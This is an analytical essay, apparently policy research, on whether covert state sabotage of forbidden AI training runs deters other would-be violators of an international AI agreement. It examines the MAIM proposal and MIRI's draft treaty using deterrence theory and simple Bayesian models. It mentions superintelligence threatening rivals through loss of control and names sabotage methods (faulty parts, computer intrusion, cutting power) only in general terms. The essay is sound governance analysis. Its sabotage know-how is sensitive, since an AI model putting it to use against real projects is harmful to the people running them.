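# Covert sabotage and the deterrence of other violators of an AI agreement

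## General deterrence and the four degrees of secrecy

An international agreement to limit AI development would need some way to respond to states that break it. One option is covert sabotage, in which a state deliberately damages a forbidden project and hides its role or does not admit it. Sabotage can set back the state it targets. It is less clear whether it also deters other states from breaking the agreement, since a government is unlikely to fear a punishment it never hears about.

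Suppose three states have joined an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. One state, the violator, exceeds the cap. Another, the enforcer, finds out and secretly ruins the training run. The third, the onlooker, has the chips and engineers to exceed the cap too, and is deciding whether to do so.

Developers train a model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. It says that rival states can probably see such projects and interfere with them at present, but warns that this could change. The enforcer might slip faulty parts into the supply chain, break into the computers or cut the power. Large engineering projects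 also fail or stall without sabotage. Their ordinary failure rate, meaning how often projects of the same kind do so, gives both the violator and the onlooker an innocent explanation for a failed training run.

### Two kinds of deterrence

Criminologists use "specific deterrence" for a punishment's effect on the person punished and "general deterrence" for its effect on everyone else who might offend. In the three-state case, specific deterrence would keep the violator from starting a second forbidden run. General deterrence would keep the onlooker from starting its first, because of what it knows or believes happens to violators.

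Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, thought that the usual distinction between general and specific deterrence rested on faulty logic. It suggests two populations, the punished and the public, each with its own theory. They proposed a single theory based on people's direct and indirect experience of both punishment and getting away with an offence. Most people have some mixture of these. A driver may have paid one fine, offended unnoticed on a dozen other nights, and heard what happened to a neighbour.

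Paternoster and Piquero (1995), in *Reconceptualizing Deterrence*, pointed out that a person can be under both kinds of deterrence at once, and that the two may reinforce each other. They then gave a questionnaire to all tenth-graders at nine high schools in and around a southeastern US city. Students who saw more risk to themselves drank and used marijuana less, and both personal and second-hand experience contributed to this. A survey of teenagers about minor offences is weak evidence about governments, but the idea that both kinds of deterrence can act at once applies to them well enough. A state can be the violator in one episode and an onlooker in another. The onlooker may have run a small forbidden experiment two years ago that nobody noticed, and the violator also watches what happens to other states.

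Stafford and Warr's attention to avoided punishment is especially relevant when punishment is secret. A later test of their model, *Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence*, found that people offended more when they, or others they knew of, had avoided punishment. This association may not be causal. Still, if the onlooker learns from its own intelligence service that the violator broke the cap, but sees no sanction, protest or sabotage, the violator will appear to have gone unpunished. Secret sabotage would then give the onlooker a false impression of impunity, which is worse than leaving it uninformed.

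All of this borrows from a theory about people under law. Mears and Stafford (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book that revises deterrence theory, limit their definition to legal punishment for crime, excluding penalties that no government imposes, though they suggest that similar processes may be at work elsewhere. They also complain that, after centuries of use, no consistent body of research supports the idea that policies based on deterrence make society appreciably safer. Anyone who applies the theory to states, which have no government above them, is therefore relying on an analogy to criminal punishment, where the evidence for deterrence is itself unsettled.

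### Real and apparent punishment

Jeremy Bentham explained why visibility matters in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He distinguished the real punishment, which the offender actually suffers, from the apparent punishment, which is the idea of it in people's minds. Only the idea can affect conduct. He wrote that the apparent punishment "does all the service", at least by way of example, which he took to be the main purpose, while the real punishment does all the harm. He also required that people connect the punishment with the offence. A state that knows of the damage to the training run, but does not link it to the broken cap, has learned little about what happens to violators.

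Another of Bentham's books, *The Rationale of Punishment*, describes a case very close to that of the ruined run. He imagined that the law punished every offender but "nobody else knew of it". No offender would foresee the punishment, and it would not serve as an example to others. The suffering would be as great as ever and would achieve almost nothing. Bentham allowed two exceptions, disablement (the offender loses the power to offend) and reformation, but called their benefit inconsiderable.

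That last judgement applies less easily to sabotage, because ruining a training run may stop the only dangerous project under way, and an enforcer could reasonably think that this justifies the whole operation. But Bentham's point about example still applies, because other potential violators cannot respond to sabotage they know nothing about, however much good it does by stopping one project.

Apparent punishment can also exceed real punishment. Bentham argued that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging him, it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang the man. By the same reasoning, a run that failed because of bad engineering would deter onlookers as well as real sabotage would, if they believed the enforcer had caused the failure. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025), a study of sabotage in world politics, gives an example of such exaggeration.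 During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards, and panicked officers became convinced that a much larger and better-directed gang was responsible.

Bentham named two ways in which people learn of a punishment: the law announces it, and officials carry it out in public. An agreement could rely on the announcement alone. Its text could warn that the members will disable forbidden projects, and the enforcer could then act in secret. Onlookers would know of the threat but have no record of it being carried out.

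### Delay and deterrence

Ruining the run delays the violator's project. It may also deter the violator from trying again and the onlooker from trying at all. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A sabotage campaign could delay a violator's project by three years and leave both governments as willing to break the cap as before. Only the effect on the onlooker bears on whether secret enforcement can restrain states other than its target.

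Rovner and colleagues would expect sabotage to be valuable mostly for the delay it causes. They define sabotage as the use of friction, the ordinary inefficiency of any organisation, to degrade a system's performance from within. They distinguish this loss of capability from subversion, which manipulates what the target does. They also describe a deterrent use of sabotage, but its intended audience is the victim rather than third parties. A saboteur may deny responsibility in public while making sure that the victim can work out who attacked it, so that the victim loses faith in its technological lead.

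Delay is easy to confuse with denial, which means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail, as distinct from making it costly. Denial works through expectations just as punishment does. Suppose that a successful run is worth *G* to the onlooker, that a ruined one costs it *C* in wasted money and time, and that the onlooker puts the chance of sabotage at *q*. Leaving ordinary failures aside, going ahead looks worthwhile when

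(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *C*, or equivalently when *q* < *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 10 and *C* is 2 (both invented values), the onlooker goes ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 83 per cent. If the enforcer ruins nine runs in ten, but so quietly that the onlooker guesses one in ten, the onlooker will start its run and probably lose it, so the enforcer stops the project without deterring anyone.

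By the same calculation, sabotage with no further penalty deters an onlooker only if it thinks failure is very likely, because it loses only its stake if the gamble fails. If sanctions increased the loss on a failed attempt from 2 to 20, an expected one-in-three chance of failure would be enough. Such sanctions usually need a stated reason, which covert sabotage by definition lacks.

The onlooker also has to think that the odds of punishment apply to itself. Stafford and Warr wanted survey researchers to ask people separately about their own risk of punishment and the risk to others. A state with better computer security than the violator has reason to think its own risk is lower.

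### Who recognises the sabotage

"Secret" covers several situations. Rovner and colleagues distinguish clandestine operations, in which the adversary sees no sign that anything is wrong, from covert ones, in which it may see the problem but cannot establish who is responsible. In their account, sabotage requires clandestine access and then produces visible results, which the victim may or may not interpret correctly. General deterrence also depends on who else interprets them correctly. In every row below, the enforcer knows what it did.

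| Who recognises sabotage | What the violator can learn | What the onlooker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | That its run failed | At most, that a run failed |
| Only the violator | That someone can reach its projects, and perhaps who and why | Nothing more, unless someone tells it |
| Some governments | The same, and perhaps that others know | That sabotage happened, if it is one of those governments |
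| The public | The same, and that everyone knows | That sabotage happened; the author and the reason may stay in dispute |

If nobody recognises the sabotage, even the violator learns nothing about enforcement. It has a failed training run and a list of suspected bugs. It may decide that training at this scale is harder than it thought and give up, but it would be drawing the wrong lesson about engineering, which a better team could correct. Rovner and colleagues describe something similar in rebellions, where governments can sabotage insurgents to make them look inept, and civilians then become less willing to back them. An onlooker might likewise conclude from the failed run that such projects seldom work, or might just as well conclude that the violator hired poor engineers.

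When only the violator works out what happened, specific deterrence becomes possible, but the violator may also improve its security and start again. Either way, it has reasons to keep quiet. Rovner and colleagues note that silence can give a victim time to rebuild its defences and study the saboteur's methods, and that a public accusation can press leaders to retaliate when they would rather not. A state that has broken an agreement has a further reason, because it would have to explain what it was training in order to complain about the sabotage. The onlooker therefore cannot count on hearing about sabotage from the victim.

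Some governments may learn of the operation while others do not, either because an intelligence service detects it or because the enforcer briefs its allies. General deterrence can then affect only the governments that know, and the most likely future violators may not be among them. If the enforcer briefs mainly its allies, it may be informing the governments that least need deterring.

Even public knowledge, the least secret of the four degrees, may not show others the connection between the punishment and the offence, which Bentham insisted on. Thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded in September 2024, and Rovner and colleagues see little doubt that Israel was responsible. In February 2025 the Israeli prime minister gave the American president a golden pager. Although the attack was public knowledge, the first commentators disagreed about its purpose.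 Some saw it as a new kind of cyberwar, others as a continuation of Israel's targeted killings, and others as an attempt to deter a larger war.

An onlooker could have the same trouble even when everyone knows the enforcer destroyed a training run. The enforcer may have been punishing a breach of the cap or trying to stay ahead of a rival. If the onlooker believes rivalry was the motive, it has no reason to think that keeping to the cap will protect its own projects. The enforcer removes much of this doubt only if it acknowledges the act and ties it to a stated violation, as in open punishment.

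### Why delay is not enough for an agreement

For two rivals, delay and a private understanding might be enough. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another, much as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance. They think the threat alone might suffice, but they doubt the situation would be stable unless states could see clearly into one another's projects.

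An agreement among many states, such as the model treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, has more potential violators to restrain, perhaps for a very long time. Barnett and Scher favour a global halt on frontier AI until the field can justify resuming, and they acknowledge that the necessary research could take decades. Suppose ten states were capable of a forbidden run and each tried once every two years. Over twenty years, the enforcers would face a hundred projects. If nobody recognised the sabotage, stopping earlier projects would do nothing to discourage later ones.

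No enforcer could safely count on a hundred sabotage operations succeeding. According to Rovner and colleagues, operations big enough to matter strategically run a high risk of discovery before they take effect, while those small enough to stay hidden tend to achieve too little. Rushing an operation makes discovery more likely. Targets also replace faulty parts and find new suppliers. Stopping projects one at a time is practical only if few states start them, so enforcers depend on most would-be violators deciding not to try.

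The members who keep to the agreement also have an interest in seeing it enforced. Each gives up the benefits of a larger model on the understanding that the others do the same. If a member learns that the violator broke the cap and sees no response, it has to consider that enforcement may have failed and that other states may be cheating too. A member that doesn't know the enforcer has fully dealt with the violation may start its own training run as insurance, even if it would have preferred that everyone keep to the cap.

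## What proposed AI regimes say about secret enforcement

Two proposals from 2025 describe how states might use sabotage to stop a forbidden AI project. Under MAIM, rival powers threaten one another's projects, with or without a treaty. MIRI's draft agreement is a treaty with a procedure for using force against violators. Both proposals call for other states to know about the threat in advance. Only MIRI's draft also requires the enforcer to announce that it has acted, with an exception for security.

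### Covert sabotage on the MAIM ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state building it alone would threaten every rival, either by gaining overwhelming power or by losing control of the system. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt. They think this deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers, and that it requires no long treaty negotiation, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

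They want rivals to clarify an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe, to reduce the risk of accidental war. Their example has five rungs, shown below. The right-hand column adds an inference about what a third state would probably see.

| Rung | Actions | What an onlooker would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Theft of trained models; hidden damage to training runs or hardware | Nothing, or a project that is going badly |
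| Overt cyberattack | Open disruption of datacentres or their power plants | An attack, perhaps with a disputed author |
| Physical attack | Strikes on datacentres or their power plants | An attack, probably with a known author |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many datacentres; threats to assets unrelated to AI | A conflict between states |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks "when subtlety proves too constraining". If the covert sabotage does enough damage, the enforcer never needs to escalate. An onlooker would then see only the cases in which covert sabotage had failed, and might conclude that it usually fails.

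### A known threat and hidden attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues write that for deterrence to hold, each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". This is demanding, because every government has to know of the threat, know that the others know, and so on. They argue that a state might otherwise misread an act of sabotage and escalate needlessly. But in the next paragraph they recommend developing more cyberattacks, and they favour some because these "leave few overt signs of intrusion" and cause little diplomatic trouble. They add that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives attackers cover.

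A state could follow both recommendations by advertising its willingness to sabotage while hiding each operation. But hiding the operations would undercut the escalation ladder, whose lower rungs are partly meant to warn a rival that worse may follow. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed run has received no warning, so the next rung will come as a surprise. It may then misread that attack in just the way the proposal was meant to prevent.

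The onlooker has even less information. Whether the enforcer's known readiness to sabotage can make up for the secrecy of its acts depends on what the onlooker is unsure about. In the calculation above, the onlooker's decision depended on *q*, the chance of sabotage. That is roughly the chance that the enforcer would notice the project, times the chance that it would then act, times the chance that it would succeed. Public threats mostly affect the onlooker's estimate of the second. Suppose the onlooker puts the three chances at 60, 90 and 50 per cent (invented, like the earlier values), which makes *q* 27 per cent. Complete confidence that the enforcer would act raises *q* only to 30 per cent, and deterring the onlooker in the earlier example took a *q* above about 83 per cent.

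More enforcers would help. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. If three rivals act independently and each has a 27 per cent chance of stopping the run, the combined chance is about 61 per cent, closer but still not enough. The true chance is probably lower, since rivals with similar sources of intelligence will tend to miss the same projects.

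Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades without either side carrying out the threat, but Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* why it is a weak comparison for sabotage of AI projects. A nuclear counterattack is very likely to succeed, and both sides understand this. Attacks on AI projects are mostly theoretical, and the victim may be able to rebuild or train its model elsewhere. A government can also display a missile without making it much less useful, but a rival that learns of a way into its computers will close it. It is therefore hard for a state to show that it can sabotage in secret, and the best evidence would be an operation that other states knew had worked. Hendrycks and colleagues were able to explain covert sabotage by comparing it to Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's enrichment programme, only because that attack became public.

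A credible threat may be enough to deter an onlooker that already believes the enforcer can find and ruin its project, but operations that an onlooker never hears about will not persuade it if it doubts this.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM's threat of sabotage to restrain the intentions of superpowers. For "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), they rely on limiting capabilities instead, because such actors are less predictable. Governments would track advanced chips, protect trained models from theft and have developers build in safeguards against misuse. It is unclear which approach would apply to many of the states that an agreement would have to restrain. A medium-sized country with a few large datacentres and a grievance about the cap, for example, is neither a superpower nor a pariah. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not intend the standoff to last for decades,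 as a halt on AI development might have to.

### Enforcement in the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

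Article XI covers suspected violations. A member with a concern notifies the suspected state, the Council and the Director-General. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If this does not settle the matter, the Council may have experts compile evidence, hold closed technical sessions or consider an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Article XI does not require the Council to publish the accusation or the finding, so onlookers may never learn of a case that ends quietly.

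Article XII permits measures that include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Any member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to, in breach of the agreement's main restrictions. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and members should treat it as a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures come first, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state need not wait for the Council's approval, though the Council reviews each action.

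The acting state must also issue a public Protective Action Statement, "at initiation or as soon as security permits". The statement has to:

- explain the protective purpose of the action;
- identify the AI activities and assets it targets;
- give the conditions under which it will end;
- commit the acting state to stop once those conditions are met.

Such a statement makes cyber sabotage an open punishment. The list does not require the acting state to publish its evidence of the violation, which would help onlookers tell enforcement from rivalry. It also does not require the state to report whether the action worked, which onlookers would want to know before risking projects of their own.

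Scher and colleagues explain why they spelled out threats that similar agreements often leave implicit. They call the deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and write that "clarity around the incentives increases the effectiveness". Being explicit also let them include limits on misuse. Their argument supports publicizing the rule more than it supports publicizing the record of enforcement. The treaty's text announces the punishment, which is one of Bentham's two ways of making a punishment known. The other, letting people see it carried out, depends on the public statements.

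In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI's governance team argues that if one country rushes to build superintelligence, others with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race unless they are certain that the project can be stopped. The team wants building superintelligence alone to be a "visible, difficult, losing bet". Secret sabotage might make the project difficult and cause it to fail, but other countries would not see that it had failed.

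### The security exception

The phrase "as soon as security permits" in Article XII leaves open whose security counts, who decides and how long the delay may last. The lack of a deadline is odd compared with Article XI, where the drafters set limits in hours and days because AI moves so quickly.

The exception hardly matters for an airstrike, because the news would probably be out within hours. It matters more for covert sabotage, because identifying the damaged assets may help the target work out how the enforcer reached them. An enforcer that hopes to use the same access again could claim for years that security does not yet permit a statement. Half of the required contents, including a promise to stop the operation, also assume that the action is still under way and would have little point if it had already ended.

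A late statement can still deter, but only states that have not yet decided whether to violate the agreement. In the earlier example of ten capable states that each try once every two years, about fifteen projects would begin during a three-year delay. Article XII has no provision for telling members confidentially during that time.

The draft does give an enforcer some reason to disclose its sabotage. Members agree not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's requirements, so a saboteur that never issues a statement has a weak claim to protection. But a government that is confident of staying hidden doesn't need that protection. Similarly, the Council can review only operations it knows about. A version of *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the Council shall report to the Conference of the Parties, but this would inform member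 governments only of operations the Council had already learned about.

A stricter rule would be easy to write. The agreement could require the acting state to publish its statement by a set date unless the Council grants an extension. Enforcers would lose some access as a result, and intelligence services would certainly object.

### Critics and defenders of MAIM

Most of the argument over MAIM concerns the United States and China, but several of the objections also apply to onlookers. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped draft the MIRI agreement, set out seven conditions for successful deterrence. He thought MAIM did poorly on two of them, which are that the deterring state can monitor the red line (the act that triggers a response) and can communicate it clearly. AI capabilities tend to improve gradually and across many tasks at once, so a state can approach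 superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney raised the same problem.

When a red line is vague, onlookers can't tell which step the victim should have avoided, even if the sabotage is well publicised. Abecassis recommended earlier lines that states could monitor more easily, for example at chip production or the concentration of computing power. The numerical caps in the MIRI draft fit that advice.

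Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM does offer a usable line, which is fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems. They also denied that deterrence always needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. They added that deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" work well enough in law.

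The legal comparison does not support secrecy. People roughly know what "reasonable" means because courts have long applied it in public. Secret sabotage sets no precedents, so a vague line would stay vague for everyone except perhaps the victims. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, if other communication fails, a state can use early escalations to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. This can work only if the rival recognises the sabotage, which is less likely with the attacks that *Superintelligence Strategy* favours because they leave few signs, and other states may miss the signal entirely.

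MAIM's defenders have a better answer on attribution, the problem of establishing who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney had listed this problem among the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disrupting projects, not by retaliating for attacks, so the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can attribute it. They are right about deterrence by denial. An onlooker that fears losing its training run may not care who would ruin it, though it must still believe that someone ruined an earlier run, or at least that such runs tend to fail. For sabotage to deter violations of an agreement, the onlooker must also connect the loss of the earlier run with a breach of the agreement's cap.

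Secrecy may also make an enforcer more willing to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotaging an American project. An untraceable attack is less likely to provoke such a response. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the editors summarise a chapter by the political scientist Karl Mueller as saying that a state can try to protect its AI projects by threatening to retaliate, but that covert attacks undermine this threat. Secrecy could therefore make sabotage more likely while giving onlookers less reason to expect it.

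Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the penalty was large enough to deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having rivals sabotage it, and on that view it might as well continue. Abecassis expected sabotage mostly to cause delay. In tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in these exercises, though he acknowledged that the sample was limited.

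Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that the threat of sabotage might steer it towards less dangerous methods. But a government would bear those costs or change its methods only if it already took the threat seriously, and an onlooker that has never knowingly seen sabotage succeed may not.

Enforcers can also sabotage the wrong project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a push towards superintelligence. They might also miss an important new algorithm. Arnold was worried about escalation between the two powers, but onlookers who learned of such mistakes could conclude from the sabotage of a harmless project that compliance offers no protection,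 or from a missed violation that cheating is safe. If the enforcer never explains its actions, they have little chance of telling a mistake from a justified action.

Researchers at RAND, the American institute that published the critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, have since proposed other ways to keep the peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Greater resilience would make sabotage less likely to succeed, including sabotage meant to enforce an agreement.

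American policy on intervention also appears unsettled. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommended an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. He also warned that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor observable. If American officials still need an exercise to work out when they would act, their readiness to act can hardly be common knowledge abroad.

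### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which would lead MIRI's coalition, have so far agreed mainly to talk. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to Stokes. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Stan (2026) also reported a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

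By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents.

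President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not undertake major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

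None of these reports mentions a cap on training, a procedure for finding violations or any penalty. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. It probably still doesn't, given that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence during the Shenzhen visit, as quoted by VOA.

The incident channel could still become awkward for a saboteur. A government whose training run failed in an alarming way might use the channel to warn the other side about a dangerous fault. If the other side had caused the failure, its officials would have to admit the sabotage or go along with a false explanation.

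## How an onlooker learns from punishment

A government considering breaking an agreement seldom knows whether the other members would punish it. It can judge from the agreement's text, perhaps some threats, and what it has heard about earlier violations. What it learns from a punishment depends on how much of the punishment it can see. A small model can quantify this.

Suppose the onlooker thinks it faces one of two regimes. An enforcing regime punishes a violation with probability *q*, and a lax regime never does. The onlooker gives probability *m* to the enforcing regime, so it puts its own chance of punishment at *m* × *q*, or *mq* for short. (In the earlier examples *q* stood for that whole chance.) If an unpunished violation is worth *G* and punishment takes away *L*, breaking the agreement looks worthwhile when

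*G* > *mq* × *L*, or equivalently when *mq* < *G* / *L*.

The loss *L* is the forfeited gain plus any further cost, so it would equal *G* + *C* in the earlier example of the ruined run.

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* = 0.3, *q* = 0.8, *G* = 40 and *L* = 100. The onlooker's chance of punishment is then *mq* = 0.24. This is below *G*/*L* = 0.4, so the onlooker violates the agreement.

With *q* fixed at 0.8, the onlooker will comply only if *m* rises above 0.5. The onlooker revises *m* using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It multiplies its odds on the enforcing regime, here 3 to 7, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the news would be under an enforcing regime than under a lax one. The ratio must exceed 7/3, or about 2.33, to raise the odds above even.

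| What the onlooker sees | Likelihood ratio | New *m* | New *mq* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open punishment | Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 | Complies |
| Nothing, not even the violation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Violates |
| A forbidden project fails; 30% fail anyway | 2.87 | 0.55 | 0.44 | Complies |
| A forbidden project fails; 60% fail anyway | 1.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Violates |
| A violation and no response | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Violates |

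### Open punishment and hidden sabotage

Open punishment makes the onlooker certain that the regime enforces the agreement, because a lax regime never punishes. The onlooker's perceived chance of punishment rises to 0.8, twice what is needed for deterrence.

Real governments would be less sure what to infer from a punishment. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Libicki (2009) considers a state that waits for a cyberattack it can easily trace, retaliates, and then justifies its policy. Other states could infer the policy from the retaliation. But Libicki warns that a single response does not establish a universal rule, and that the retaliator may seem to have one rule for the weak and another for the strong.

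The model's result can hold despite some of this doubt. Suppose the onlooker thinks that even under a lax regime, one power would attack a rival's forbidden project in two cases out of ten and call it enforcement. The likelihood ratio for an announced attack is then 0.8/0.2, or 4. This raises *m* to about 0.63 and *mq* to about 0.51, which is still enough.

Now suppose that the enforcer hides the sabotage, the violator hides the failure, and the onlooker never learned of the violation. The onlooker would see nothing under either regime, so *m* stays at 0.3 and it goes ahead. Libicki similarly distinguishes public cyberattacks, where everyone is watching the response, from private ones, where the contest is only between two leaderships.

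Even this result may make secrecy look better than it is, because an onlooker that suspects undetected cheating may find a long period without news of punishment suspicious. Suppose it thinks that each year brings a one-in-five chance of a violation under either regime, and that an enforcing regime would punish half of its cases openly. A year without news of punishment is then certain under a lax regime and 92 per cent likely under an enforcing one. Ten such years would lower *m* to about 0.16. A more trusting government would attribute the lack of news to good behaviour and leave *m* unchanged.

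For a harsher penalty to make up for the onlooker's doubt, the loss would have to rise from 100 to about 167 with *mq* at 0.24. Libicki notes that deterrence needs a higher penalty when the chance of being caught is low, but that third parties are then more likely to find the penalty disproportionate, since they don't know what else the attacker got away with. If the enforcer keeps the harsher penalty secret too, the onlooker has no reason to raise its estimate of what it would lose.

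### A failed project with an uncertain cause

Often the onlooker will see something between these extremes. It knows that a state has broken the cap and later learns that the project has collapsed, but not why. Let *r* be the ordinary failure rate, and assume that sabotage always causes failure. Under a lax regime the project fails with probability *r*. Under an enforcing regime, sabotage ruins it with probability *q*, and if the saboteurs miss it, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, it may still fail in the ordinary way. The likelihood ratio is therefore

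(*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*) / *r*.

If three in ten such projects would fail without sabotage, the ratio is 0.86/0.3, or about 2.87. That raises *m* to about 0.55 and *mq* to 0.44, and the onlooker complies. If six in ten would fail without sabotage, the ratio is only about 1.53, *m* rises to 0.40 and *mq* to 0.32, and the onlooker violates. The onlooker switches from complying to violating at an ordinary failure rate of 0.375. Sabotage is equally effective above and below that rate, but above it, ordinary failure is too plausible an explanation for the onlooker to be deterred.

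People do reason from failure rates in this way. In *Cover Stories*, a study of how governments keep covert action deniable, Joseph and Malis (2025) cite the Iranian dissidents living in Europe in the late 1980s, who were much more likely than the average European to die in what looked like a robbery gone wrong. They write that Germany indicted Iran's Revolutionary Guards without direct evidence of their involvement. Fatal robberies are rare, so several among one small group of exiles were hard to attribute to chance. Failed training runs are probably too common to arouse the same suspicion.

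Onlookers may also misjudge the rate of sabotage. Libicki lists bad software, human error and natural accidents as innocent causes of computer failure, and notes that investigators traced the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to untended trees in Ohio. But he expects the public to blame hostile action for any spectacular failure. When an airliner crashed in New York in November 2001, the city reacted for several hours as though terrorists had struck again. A government that assumes hostile action in this way will attribute more sabotage to the enforcer than it carried out.

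There is no long record of forbidden training runs for estimating *r*, and the MAIM paper describes training runs as hard to predict. Suppose the onlooker thinks 0.3 and 0.6 are equally likely. The ratio is then about 1.98 and *mq* is 0.37, just short of what is needed. A single failure is therefore too weak a signal, although a second might be enough.

A visible success changes an onlooker's beliefs more than a visible failure does. Under an enforcing regime, a forbidden project escapes sabotage only one time in five, so one visible success divides the onlooker's odds that the regime is enforcing by five, whatever the ordinary failure rate. If that rate is 0.3, the enforcer needs two visible failures to make up for one success, and if it is 0.6, the enforcer needs four. This puts an enforcer that works in secret at a disadvantage, because the violator will want to publicise a success and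 conceal a failure.

### Deniability and information

Governments have good reasons to keep retaliation quiet. Libicki points out that a government that retaliates quietly doesn't have to reveal its evidence, and that the state it hits faces no public pressure to hit back. These advantages disappear once onlookers are convinced that retaliation took place, but until then onlookers learn little about enforcement.

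The model gives an exact form of this trade-off. Let *s* be the probability the onlooker gives to sabotage once it has seen the project fail. If sabotage was the cause, the regime enforces. If it wasn't, then either the regime is lax or its saboteurs missed, and with the values above the probability of an enforcing regime falls to about 0.08. Putting the two together,

new *m* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.08.

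The onlooker's belief in enforcement, *m*, rises linearly with its suspicion of sabotage, *s*. For *m* to reach 0.5, *s* must reach about 0.46, whatever the ordinary failure rate. The onlooker's suspicion passes that level when three in ten projects fail without sabotage (*s* is 0.51) but falls short when six in ten do (*s* is 0.34). An enforcer that wants the failure to deter the onlooker therefore has to let it think sabotage about as likely as not.

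Joseph and Malis reach a related result by modelling a government that wants to escape blame. In their model, a leader can act openly, covertly, both ways or not at all. An audience sees any open action and the outcome, and may also see direct evidence of covert action. It then decides whether to punish a leader it suspects of being unscrupulous. The difficult case for the leader is an "unexplained success", in which the government gets the outcome it wanted without acting openly and the audience must judge whether luck or covert action was the cause.

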